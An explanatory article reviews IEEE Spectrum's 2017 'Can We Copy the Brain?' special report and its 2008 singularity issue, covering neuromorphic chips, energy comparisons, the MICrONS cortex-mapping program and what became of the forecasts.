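# IEEE Spectrum's 2017 special report "Can We Copy the Brain?"

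## What the report contained and how it followed the 2008 Singularity issue

IEEE Spectrum is the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In June 2017 it published a special report, "Can We Copy the Brain?", on whether engineers could make machines intelligent by imitating brains. The articles covered brain-inspired computer chips, maps of brain wiring, robots that navigate like rats, Europe's Human Brain Project, machine consciousness, and when computers might match people. In June 2008 the magazine had published a special report on the singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people design still smarter ones and change becomes explosive. Several people contributed to both reports.

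### The articles and the case for them

Spectrum editor Glenn Zorpette made the opening argument in *Can We Copy the Brain?* (2017). He began with the mid-1940s, when a few people conceived the general-purpose computer, a processing unit that works through stored instructions and data. Transistors and integrated circuits then made that design enormously fast. Yet machines performing tens of quadrillions of operations per second still could not converse easily with people, anticipate their needs or "reliably navigate our world". Meanwhile, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to be gradually coming to an end. Zorpette saw two possibilities for what might come next, quantum computers and machines with something like human cognition, and found the second more interesting. Large research programs in the United States and Europe were studying the brain,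 and engineers were already using some of the results in software and chips that learn.

Zorpette opens with two different complaints. Slowing progress in chips is a reason to want more efficient hardware, and the brain is a good place to look for it. Computers' failure to understand people is a separate problem that more efficient hardware won't necessarily solve. The opening shows that something was missing in 2017, but not that it had to come from neuroscience.

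The IEEE Signal Processing Society reproduced this opening under the special report's title and credited it to Zorpette. An introductory essay also circulates as "Why We Should Copy the Brain". Zorpette is its most likely author, based on the society's credit rather than a byline. In describing the whole issue, the society mentioned only "the editors", so it isn't certain who commissioned and assembled the rest.

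Some articles had one title in print and another online. The main ones were these:

- In IEEE Spectrum's *The brain as computer* (2017), with the longer online title "The Brain as Computer: Bad at Math, Good at Everything Else", the physicist Karlheinz Meier compared brains with processors and reviewed neuromorphic computing, the building of hardware whose parts work somewhat like nerve cells and their connections.
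- In IEEE Spectrum's *What intelligent machines need to learn from the Neocortex* (2017), Jeff Hawkins, cofounder of the company Numenta, drew lessons for machines from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain.
- Jennifer Hasler, an electrical engineer, argued in "We Could Build an Artificial Brain Right Now" (in print, "A Road Map for the Artificial Brain") that existing technology would be enough for large brainlike systems.
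- Lee Gomes (2017), in *The neuromorphic chip's make-or-break moment*, reported on the struggle to get neuromorphic chips out of the laboratory and into products. The online title was blunter: "Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity".
- IEEE Spectrum's *AI Designers Find Inspiration in Rat Brains* (2017) covered an attempt to reverse engineer one cubic millimeter of brain tissue in the hope of better software.
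- "Why Rat-Brained Robots Are So Good at Navigating Unfamiliar Terrain" dealt with robots that borrow the rat's way of keeping track of where it is.
- Megan Scudellari reported on a change of direction at Europe's big brain-research program in "The Human Brain Project Reboots".
- The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote "Can We Quantify Machine Consciousness?"
- For IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the editors asked technologists and "visionaries" when computers would be as capable as brains, and whether the prospect worried them.

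Crowder (2017) recommended the issue to readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under the title "The Benefits of Building an Artificial Brain" rather than "Can We Copy the Brain?"

### What "copying the brain" can mean

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse if those signals are strong enough together. The signals cross between neurons at junctions called synapses, some of which pass on a signal more strongly than others. Much of what an animal learns seems to consist of changes in the strength of these synapses and in which neurons connect.

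Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of the nervous system. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe that system when they treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A unit with two inputs, each worth 1 when active, computes "and" if it needs a total of 2 to switch on, and "or" if it needs only 1. A network with enough of these units can carry out complicated logic.

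A modern artificial neuron is usually a line of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight, which stands in for the strength of a synapse; it adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. Deep learning means training a network with many layers of such units. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the answer is from the right one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more examples, often many millions of times. The units mostly don't resemble living cells in any other way, and this procedure doesn't require them to.

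An engineer who wants to copy the brain has to decide how much of it to copy, and three quite different projects are called "copying the brain."

One approach is to imitate the brain's components. Neuromorphic engineers build circuits that behave somewhat like neurons and synapses, hoping to gain speed or save electricity. Such a chip could succeed without being intelligent if it ran an ordinary program on a fraction of the power.

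Engineers can borrow the brain's wiring or its methods. Hawkins and the researchers working on the rat-inspired robots borrowed methods, looking for organizing ideas in real brains that might improve a machine's performance. Such ideas can run as software on a conventional computer. They are useful if they make the machine better at its job, even if the biology behind them later turns out to be wrong.

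Another approach is whole-brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain in enough detail that it behaves as that brain would. Mind uploading is emulation that is also meant to let the person survive. Wiley's *Transcending Biology* (2018), a summary of a workshop held by the nonprofit Carboncopies, distinguished the two, noting that a working model might reproduce someone's mental functions without settling whether that person had survived. Both would require an enormous amount of measurement of one person's brain, which neither a neuromorphic chip nor a navigation program needs.

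Success at one of these projects is weak evidence that the others will succeed. Most of the 2017 articles were about components and methods. Whole brains came up mainly in the survey, where, for instance, the economist Robin Hanson made his forecast depend on whether anyone managed to emulate them. The 2008 issue focused much more on whole brains and on the people who hoped to escape death by copying their own.

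### The 2008 Singularity issue

Zorpette also wrote the introduction to the 2008 issue, *Waiting for the Rapture*. In it he criticized the belief that people then alive would upload their minds and live indefinitely, which he associated above all with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His reason for a journalist to doubt this, "Because we all know it's wrong," is a weak argument. He also remarked that the believers' predicted dates fall conveniently within their own lifetimes, which is a fair reason for suspicion but not much of an argument either. His stronger argument was that what researchers knew about how a brain produces consciousness "adds up to almost nothing", so no one could say that mind uploading, which depends on that knowledge, would arrive within the next few decades.

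Zorpette accepted the idea of a conscious machine but disputed the timetable. He considered the brain a very odd computer whose behavior follows from its inputs and its internal physics and chemistry, and he concluded that engineers would eventually re-create all its functions, including consciousness. He complained that fear of death had displaced the better discussion, about what would happen as computers became "really and truly ridiculously powerful".

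Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, made a more careful case against the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He first denied that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and over those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He thought his own lifetime, from 1956 on, had brought less change. Believers in acceleration point to a chart of productivity that turns sharply upward around 1750, but Nordmann attributed the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labor, rather than to invention.

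Next Nordmann granted the acceleration for the sake of argument, but disputed the inference that it would continue. Moore's Law held for so long partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and the industry itself expected physical limits. Other fields have no such plan. His best example is the link between brain and computer. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone; four years later the figure was 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this growth and expected such links to match speech by 2020. At the same rate, twentyfold every four years, the figure in 2020 would be about 1.4 million bits a minute, or some 3,000 letters a second. Nordmann pointed out that the extrapolation leaves out the intense concentration needed to send each bit, and that nobody could remove this need without knowing far more about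 how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

He also argued that such claims go unchallenged because large projects combine many disciplines and each expert has to take the others' word. As a result, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". This argument applies well beyond the singularity, including to big brain-research programs.

The grandmother example is the weaker part of the case. It shows how much inventions changed daily life, but the singularity depends on whether a machine could improve on its own design. One such machine would matter a great deal even if household technology had not changed for fifty years. A reader using the name TomC made much the same point in a 2009 comment on the article, saying that a history of acceleration supports the idea of a singularity but isn't required for one.

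The issue ended with an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had launched the modern singularity movement. In *Signs of the singularity*, Vinge (2008) stood by his earlier statement that, barring catastrophes, he would be surprised if the singularity hadn't happened by 2030. He conceded part of Nordmann's point, since anyone who turns a trend into an outright forecast risks embarrassment. But he thought that two trends, the long growth of complexity in living things and the rapid improvement of hardware, made a singularity at least possible. He thought it could come through superhuman AI, through people made smarter by computers or biomedical means, or through intelligence that emerges from the internet or from a world full of tiny networked processors.

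Vinge's five routes make his position harder to refute than the one Nordmann attacked, but also vaguer. Some are so gradual that people could argue afterwards about whether anything had happened, so it is hard to say what would count against him. He was more definite about speed. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he imagined an experiment that finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and on the rise of humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. But the worm spread quickly because it copied finished code, which tells us little about how fast a machine could invent something better than itself. The comparison with early humans is more relevant, but the changes they made took much longer than the hours Vinge imagined.

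*Reverse engineering the brain* (Adee, 2008) was the issue's main report on copying actual brains. Sally Adee, then a journalism intern at the magazine, wrote about David Adler, who used electron-beam microscopes to work out the wiring diagrams of advanced microprocessors. Biologists at Janelia Farm, a research campus in Virginia, wanted his help to do the same for the fruit fly. Adler saw no barrier in principle to building a working duplicate of the human brain in silicon. "The fact that it's made out of meat is a red herring," he told Adee, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Reverse engineering the brain, IEEE Spectrum article* (2008). He imagined something like Google's maps, in which his microscope would supply the satellite view, another laboratory's labeled neurons would provide the street names, and recordings of brain activity would show the live traffic.

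Gerry Rubin, Janelia's director, was more cautious. He called the fly brain a 20-year problem and said that solving it would bring researchers "one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind", a remark quoted in a blogger's review of the issue, *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008). His 20-year estimate has held up well for the wiring. A team at Janelia began slicing and photographing an adult fly's brain in 2013, and The New York Times (2024) reported on the finished map sixteen years after Adee's article. But Rubin was talking about solving the brain, and much of that work remains after the wiring is mapped.

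### From one issue to the other

Neither Zorpette's 2017 opening nor the editors' introduction to the survey mentions the 2008 issue. The editors may have had that issue in mind, and a reader can see continuity between the two, but the editors did not announce it as an aim.

The clearest connection between the two issues is an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2008 the science writer John Horgan, a skeptic, went through the arithmetic behind much singularity talk. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses and each handles ten pulses a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers were expected to pass that figure within a decade, and they did. Zorpette cited the same quantity, "tens of quadrillions", in his opening to argue that machines still lacked understanding. Horgan had objected that hardware was no use without the brain's software, and that neuroscientists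 didn't know how neurons encode information. By 2017 that gap had become the special report's subject. Similarly, Nordmann used a warning about Moore's Law against the singularitarians in 2008, and Zorpette later used it as a reason to try brainlike machines.

Most contributors in 2017 asked what an engineer could usefully take from a brain, whereas those in 2008 had argued over whether runaway machine intelligence was coming and whether it would save anyone then alive. The philosopher, the nanotechnology critic and the novelist did not return, and more of the report came from people who built chips or modeled the cortex. But Koch and Tononi wrote for both issues, and Hanson and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had contributed articles in 2008, answered the survey in 2017. Hawkins, who had given a short statement in 2008, wrote a full article. Spectrum also invited Kurzweil, the chief target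 of "Waiting for the Rapture", to answer the survey, and ran his forecast beside the others without editorial comment.

The tone was also friendlier, though no more modest. Of the ten technologists and scientists whom Spectrum polled in 2008, the blogger counted only three who expected a singularity within 70 years. Hawkins, one of the doubters, expected machines more intelligent than people but no runaway growth, arguing that exponential growth always runs short of resources. His 2017 article was consistent with that view, and in it he predicted that brain science and AI would together produce "a new epoch of intelligent machines" within 20 years. Zorpette now looked forward to machines that would be "our intellectual partners" in medicine and science, with some of the irrationality and creative ferment of human thought. He had also believed in such machines in 2008, but had spent most of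 that introduction on people who wanted to move their minds into them.

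## Chips built from spiking neurons

The processor in a desktop computer is built from logic gates. Each gate takes in two binary values, 0 or 1, and passes one to the next gate, with all the gates synchronized by a master clock. Neuromorphic engineers build with spiking neurons instead. In IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, Lee Gomes described a spiking neuron as a node that measures the electrical pulses on a circuit and sends out pulses when enough arrive within a certain time.

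A common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic circuits, lists as the type in IBM's TrueNorth chip. The neuron stores one number, v. While no pulses arrive, v decays:

v(t) = v(t₀) × exp(−(t − t₀)/τ)

Here t₀ is the time of the last pulse, and τ is a time constant. The smaller τ is, the faster the stored value decays. Each incoming pulse adds the weight of its connection to v. If v reaches the threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and v returns to zero.

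For example, a neuron with τ = 10 ms, a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 1 fires if pulses arrive at 0, 1 and 2 ms. The first pulse raises v to 0.4, which decays to 0.36 before the second raises it to 0.76. That decays to 0.69 before the third raises it to about 1.09, which is above the threshold. If the pulses arrive at 0, 5 and 10 ms instead, v decays more between them and reaches only about 0.79, so the neuron doesn't fire. An ordinary artificial neuron, which just adds up its weighted inputs, would get 1.2 both times.

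Spiking chips save energy in the gaps between pulses. The decay depends only on elapsed time, so a digital chip can leave a neuron alone until the next pulse and then calculate the decay in one step. In an analog chip, the charge leaks away on its own. A clocked circuit uses energy on each tick even when nothing has changed, unless its designers have provided a way to switch parts of it off. But a spiking chip saves much less energy if its neurons fire often. In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, Hasler and Marr (2013) estimated that neurons in the brain average about one pulse every two seconds, and that a hundredfold increase in this rate would raise power consumption at least a hundredfold.

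### Meier's physical model of a network

Karlheinz Meier's article for the special report began by comparing computers and brains at arithmetic. A cellphone's processors can perform more than 100 billion multiplications or similar operations a second on a few watts, while the brain uses about 20 watts and may need a minute for one long multiplication. Meier wrote that the brain is good at "processing a continuous stream of information" from its surroundings and acting on it. Conventional computers, Meier argued, would struggle with tasks such as understanding language and running up stairs, however much energy they consumed. The language example is now out of date, because deep learning on conventional chips handles conversation well.

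Meier's full article, which circulates in translation as Tech in Japan's *The brain is like a computer*, compared three large systems. SpiNNaker, led by Steve Furber at the University of Manchester, is the closest to an ordinary computer. Each of its chips has 18 ARM processors, the kind used in phones, which run the neurons as software. In 2016 the machine had 500,000 processors, each able to simulate up to 1,000 neurons. TrueNorth's 5.4 billion transistors form a million digital neurons and 256 million very simple synapses, rather than processors of this kind, and its memory is placed among the circuits that use it.

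BrainScaleS, which Meier's group built at Heidelberg University, is the closest of these systems to biology. Europe's Human Brain Project funded both it and SpiNNaker. BrainScaleS represents each neuron with a small analog circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a cell's does. Together the circuits form a physical version of the network, whose parts all change at once without a clock. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* contrasts this approach with conventional simulation, which calculates what a network would do. Koch and Tononi thought that the difference might affect whether a machine could be conscious. The full system had 4 million neurons and a billion synapses on silicon wafers, and it ran 10,000 times faster than living tissue. At that speed a day of brain activity takes under nine seconds, which is useful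 for studying slow processes such as learning and development.

The drawback is that no two analog circuits are exactly alike, so operators have to calibrate them. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge*, a review of brain-inspired vision systems, says that neurons built as circuits use less power than neurons written as software but are harder to change.

Meier thought that efficient brainlike hardware was well within the limits of physics. The brain uses about 10 femtojoules to send one signal across a synapse (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), which is enough to charge the gates of 20 transistors at about 0.5 femtojoules each. But this comparison leaves out the wiring. Hasler and Marr estimated that sending a pulse a long way across a chip takes about 120 femtojoules, and sending it to the chip next door takes about 31,000. One pulse can serve many synapses, so the energy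 per synaptic signal is lower than these figures, but most of the difficulty is clearly in moving signals around. TrueNorth's energy use is consistent with this. Meier reported that it used 26,000 femtojoules per synaptic signal, far less than a simulation on a general-purpose computer but thousands of times more than the brain.

Meier also conceded that nobody knew which features of the brain matter for computing and which are leftovers of evolution. Deep learning had achieved impressive results with extremely simple neurons. He hoped that neuromorphic machines would help settle how much biological detail is worth copying.

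### Hasler's brain in a rack

Jennifer Hasler was bolder, arguing in detail in a 2013 paper with Bo Marr that a brain-scale system could be built with existing technology. The system's basic part is a floating-gate transistor, similar to the devices that store data in flash memory. Electric charge trapped in the transistor stores the strength of a synapse, and the same transistor applies that strength to the incoming signal, so the machine doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory.

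Hasler and Marr estimated that a human brain would take 300,000 chips with 3 million neurons each. With 30 chips stacked in each package and 100 packages on each board, 30 centimeters square, the system would fill 100 boards, or "a small rack computer". The chips would cost about $20 million. A digital machine of the same capacity would need 10 to 20 million chips and about 40,000 boards.

A chip with 3 million neurons would draw about 50 milliwatts for computing, so 300,000 such chips would draw roughly 15 kilowatts, or 750 times as much as a brain. Hasler and Marr said that analog circuits could "potentially" match the brain's efficiency, but these figures come from a deliberately conservative chip design that did not match it. The estimate also went beyond "existing technology", because it assumed transistors with 10-nanometer features, while the smallest flash devices that manufacturers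 had announced in 2013 were at 15. Hasler and Marr thought the risk that the industry wouldn't reach 10 nanometers was very low.

They wrote that "probably the largest hurdle is not about what we can build" but finding out how nervous systems compute so efficiently and putting that to use. They expected any useful machine to learn most of its synaptic strengths, but described learning in spiking networks as a wide-open research problem. Most readers would not call a rack with enough neurons an artificial brain if there were no good way to set its quadrillion connections. Hasler's claim is best read as one about manufacturing, and as such it is fairly persuasive.

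### The search for a use

Gomes's article drew on a March 2017 workshop at IBM's Almaden research center, where the field's leaders were unusually frank about the chips' commercial prospects. Furber said that neuromorphic systems had few users and took specialized knowledge to operate, and that there was "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application where neuromorphic outperforms the alternative". Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo worried that the field would waste the excitement on toy problems. Typical demonstrations at the time included a simple robot that found its way down a mountain trail and another that rolled over squares of a chosen color.

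Gomes wrote that researchers at first had not agreed on what the chips were for, beyond some use in brain research. When deep learning took off, they found they could run its networks on their hardware at low power. IBM demonstrated TrueNorth with a deep network that classified images. Much of the field came to define success as supplying efficient deep-learning chips, for server farms first and for phones later.

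This put neuromorphic computing in competition with Nvidia, Intel and Google. Most of the computation in deep learning is matrix multiplication, which very simple circuits can do by repeatedly multiplying and adding 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Chipmakers could strip down designs they already understood, as Google had with its Tensor Processing Unit, and they already had the programming tools and trained engineers. The neuromorphic field was much smaller, with a conference that drew a few hundred people.

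William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a Stanford professor, denied that the new chips even had an energy advantage. He said the TrueNorth demonstrations used an early form of deep learning that was much less accurate than current systems, and that the advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Dally worked for the main competitor, but his objection is a good one, because a less accurate network can usually be smaller, and a smaller network needs less energy on any chip. Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose group had got networks running on TrueNorth, said that choosing a suitable network and moving it to the chip was still "a challenge".

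The neuromorphic researchers mostly accepted the criticism and asked for more time. Eliasmith wanted sturdier hardware with more neurons and connections, and better theory about what such systems do well and badly, and he was encouraged by regular improvements. Bruno Olshausen of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the field shouldn't rely solely on deep learning, because chips that compute as neurons do might someday surpass it. Some at the workshop also thought deep learning might soon stall. It didn't, so neuromorphic chips have not yet been tested as the fallback they had in mind.

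Gomes ended with a more basic doubt, that researchers did not know whether spikes are central to how the mind works or just a by-product of how cells signal. Airplanes succeeded only after inventors stopped copying flapping wings and worked out lift and thrust, and critics thought neuromorphic engineers were still copying the brain without understanding its principles. The usual reply was that people know enough about the brain to start, even if they don't know everything. That is a reasonable defense of the research, but it gives customers no reason to expect a better product.

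### Watts and work

Dally's complaint about accuracy reflects a wider problem with energy comparisons. Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, so the brain's 20-watt figure is of little use without knowing how much work the brain does in a given time.

Comparing power alone understates how much less efficient a simulation on Japan's K supercomputer was than the brain. In the slides for *Brain Science in the Information Age*, Meier said the simulation covered about 1 percent of a brain, drew 13 megawatts and ran 1,500 times slower than biology. One percent of a brain uses about 0.2 watts, so the computer drew 65 million times as much power. Because it also took 1,500 seconds to reproduce one second of activity, it used nearly 100 billion times as much energy. Meier's own figure was 10 billion, but the inputs are rough enough that a tenfold difference isn't surprising.

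In April 2024, Intel (2024) announced Hala Point, a microwave-oven-sized machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips, 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. That is about 11,000 times the brain's power per neuron, assuming the brain has 100 billion neurons. But Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than biology, which lowers the ratio to under 600 if it draws full power while doing so. Counting synapses raises the ratio again, to around 5,000, because Hala Point has only about 110 per neuron. None of these is the true figure, because nobody has shown that a neuron on the chip does the same work as a living one.

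A chip's energy advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* reported that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose microprocessor on a video task. The microprocessor was simulating TrueNorth's own type of network, which is slow and not how anyone would normally build a video system. A buyer would want to know how much energy the best conventional program needs to identify the same objects equally well.

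Intel's headline figure for Hala Point, as much as 15 trillion operations per second per watt on a conventional deep network, has a similar weakness. According to a footnote, the test network received random noise as input, had nine-tenths of its connections removed and kept only a tenth of its neurons active. The test therefore measured how efficiently the hardware could work under favorable conditions, but not whether it would produce a useful answer.

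### What became of the forecasts

Gomes reported that optimists thought commercial products for server farms could appear in as few as two years, or by 2019. Gomes also reported that Furber, asked about low-power components for mobile phones, said five years, with 80 percent confidence.

The server products came late and in small numbers. Intel made its earlier Loihi machines available to hundreds of researchers, but it had not commercialized them by 2024 and would not commercialize Hala Point either, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024). Intel called Hala Point a research prototype. In a Nature review, Kudithipudi (2025) and 22 other researchers were still setting out how the field could grow. According to UC San Diego's *Scaling up Neuromorphic Computing for More Efficient and Effective AI*, their message was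 that neuromorphic computing needs to scale up to compete with current computing methods.

SpiNNaker's successor has come closest to what the optimists had in mind. Its chip, SpiNNaker2, has 152 ARM cores, and a Dresden company sells racks of them. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, relayed the company's figures of 70,000 chips built, 12 racks deployed, 30 customers and $90 million in funding. That is a real business, but tiny by server-market standards. Smaller devices are on sale too. In September 2026 BrainChip (2026) launched a neuromorphic card that plugs into a desktop or industrial computer. It pitched the card to developers for evaluation, so it was still looking for the high-volume application that Furber had found missing.

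The deadline for Furber's phone forecast passed in 2022. That year, *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* noted that "the application of this technology remains limited", partly because designers had tailored many systems to particular uses. That is hard to reconcile with the technology being in mass-market phones. Phones did start running neural networks locally, as neuromorphic enthusiasts had hoped, but on conventional circuits.

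Furber had been much surer that the chips would help people study the brain, and the record on that is better. He later counted about 450 remote users and 5 million jobs on SpiNNaker, which had grown to a million processors. Heidelberg University (2026) reported in January that the first BrainScaleS system was at least about ten times as efficient as conventional methods on a reduced version of a standard neuroscience model. This usage and efficiency are roughly what one would expect of a useful laboratory instrument, though they don't amount to discoveries about the brain.

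Sandia National Laboratories received Hala Point in February 2024, according to Sandia Lab News' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* (2024). Some of the most interesting recent work on spiking chips has little to do with brains or deep learning. In 2025 the Sandia researchers Brad Theilman and James Aimone showed that a network of spiking neurons on Loihi 2 could solve partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow and the bending of a beam. They used the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and turns the problem into a large set of linear equations. Each piece affects only its neighbors, which suits a chip that handles local signals efficiently. The result is surprising for a brainlike chip, since the online headline of Meier's article described the brain as "Bad at Math".

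The doubt about spikes may also matter less commercially than it did in 2017. Until October 2026, the Dresden company was called SpiNNcloud, after SpiNNaker's spiking neural networks. It is now called Sparxity and promotes hardware that skips unneeded work in AI models. Intel's efficiency test likewise ran a conventional deep network, with units that send a signal only when their value has changed enough. Both approaches copy the brain in staying inactive most of the time, which saves electricity whether or not spikes have anything to do with thought.

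## Borrowing methods from the cortex and from rat navigation

Engineers can borrow the brain's methods without using neuromorphic chips, but they need to know what real neurons are doing, which in 2017 was often the harder problem. The special report described a government program that was still searching the visual cortex for useful methods, and it included Jeff Hawkins's argument that he had already found some. Jean Kumagai wrote about engineers who had borrowed a method from rats and got it working on robots years earlier.

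### A cubic millimeter of visual cortex

In *AI Designers Find Inspiration in Rat Brains*, IEEE Spectrum reported on a five-year, $100 million program called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, or MICrONS. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The article opens with the three-year-old daughter of Harvard neuroscientist David Cox, who recognized a camel's skeleton in a museum months after seeing a camel in a picture book. A deep-learning program of the time needed thousands of labeled pictures to learn what a camel looks like. Researchers call the child's ability one-shot learning, and IARPA wanted machines that had it. BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of a Segway, which people recognize after seeing just one, and said that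 AI "can't do that".

Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the program, said that neuroscientists could record either single neurons or large regions, but knew little about how thousands of neurons work together. The teams therefore aimed to map a cubic millimeter of rodent visual cortex, which they expected to contain about 50,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. They also had to record the neurons' activity, because the wiring alone doesn't reveal much.

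Cox led a team with $28 million of the money, according to MIT Technology Review's *Searching Rat Brains for Clues on How to Make Smarter Machines* (2016). The team first trained rats to tell two lumpy objects apart. Each rat faced a screen and two spouts, and got juice for licking the left spout when it saw one object and the right spout when it saw the other. The objects appeared at different angles, so the rat couldn't just memorize two pictures. The researchers then filmed the rat's visual cortex through a laser microscope that makes active neurons glow, to see how the activity changed as the rat improved.

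That microscope couldn't show the fine fibers between neurons, so the researchers had to kill the animal for the next steps. They cut out a cubic millimeter of its cortex and sent it to Argonne National Laboratory, where X-rays produced a coarse map of its cells and blood vessels. The map would help them find the filmed neurons in much sharper electron-microscope images. To make those images, Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard planned to cut the cube into 33,000 slices, each 30 nanometers thick, and scan them with 61 electron beams at once. Software would follow every fiber from slice to slice, and the team would match the resulting wiring diagram to the film.

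The software sometimes lost a fiber or confused it with another. The work was also slow. Cox's team had taken two weeks to image and reconstruct a cube a tenth of a millimeter on each side, and at that rate a cubic millimeter would have taken about 38 years. In the program's second phase, the teams had to cut the time for the small cube to a few hours.

To apply findings about the brain's wiring to AI, Cox planned to train rats and artificial networks on the same task and look for connection patterns that only the rats had. He also wanted to know which stage of visual processing changed most during learning, and whether the same stage changed in the artificial network. This was a reasonable way to look for hints, although a difference between the rats and the networks could be an accident of evolution rather than a better method.

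George Church, a Harvard geneticist, led another MICrONS team with Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon University. Church thought errors in tracing fibers would accumulate over a whole cubic millimeter. He proposed giving every neuron in a mouse its own genetic sequence, or barcode, which sequencing machines could read at both ends of the cell. Nobody would need to trace the path in between, so the slices could be 20 micrometers thick, more than 600 times as thick as Lichtman's. Church and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had shown the barcodes worked, but as of 2017 they had not used them to produce a wiring diagram.

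Others have since taken the idea further. The University of Illinois' *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* (2026) described Connectome-seq, in which proteins carry RNA barcodes to the synapses and anchor them there. The researchers isolate the synapses and read which barcodes appear in pairs. Boxuan Zhao, whose group developed the method, said that most sequencing techniques show where a neuron reaches but not which cell it connects to.

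### What MICrONS delivered

Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Princeton University produced the program's main dataset from a mouse rather than a rat. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how Baylor recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons while the mouse watched video clips. The Allen Institute cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and spent about six months imaging them. Princeton then led the reconstruction, which contains more than 200,000 cells, including some that are not neurons, and about half a billion synapses, almost exactly Spectrum's figure. In 1979 Francis Crick, the codiscoverer of DNA's structure, had given the wiring and firing of a cubic millimeter of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for.

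Crick asked for an exact diagram and the firing of every neuron, and the consortium hasn't quite managed either. Clay Reid of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that software had found all the synapses, but people had not verified every connection. Neuroscientists have still learned a good deal from the data. For instance, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across layers and visual areas.

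The mouse watched its videos without having to learn a task, so the dataset can't show what changes in the cortex as an animal learns to recognize an object. That was Cox's question, and probably the one closest to one-shot learning. IARPA's program page *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* still listed Harvard among the main contractors in December 2020, but the agency's summary of January 2022 did not.

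The older page listed the program's ultimate goals for AI as one-shot learning, grouping unlabeled data and working out the contents of a scene, all approaching human proficiency. IARPA's later summary, *MICrONS* (2022), reported narrower achievements. In mid-2019, a "neurally informed algorithm" outperformed the state of the art as a proof of concept, and by the end of the program the teams had delivered software that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes.

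A method that Baylor researchers and others published that year gives a good idea of what this meant. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed pictures to mice and recorded thousands of neurons. They used a model of the neurons to remove random variation from the responses, and calculated how similar the responses were for millions of pairs of pictures. Then they trained an image classifier to reduce two errors together:

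total error = classification error + λ × similarity error

The similarity error is large when two pictures produce similar responses in the network but not in the mouse's cortex, or the other way round. The number λ sets how much this error counts. Networks trained this way were harder to fool with noise or adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture chosen to make a classifier mislabel it.

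The method needed recordings of activity but not a wiring diagram, the slowest part of MICrONS. It may not need much information from the mouse either. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, attributed part of the benefit to a preference for broad patches of light and dark over fine detail. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the mouse's responses with a simple comparison of pixels and still got some protection against noise and one kind of attack, though not against others. The mouse data may still contribute something, but the method remains far from matching a child's ability to recognize a camel.

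AI developers achieved something close to one-shot learning without a map of the cortex. A current model trained on enormous collections of text and images can often take a single picture of an unfamiliar device, along with its name, and pick the device out of other pictures. BrainFacts said AI couldn't do this. However, the model has already seen far more data than any child, so it doesn't learn as efficiently as a child does.

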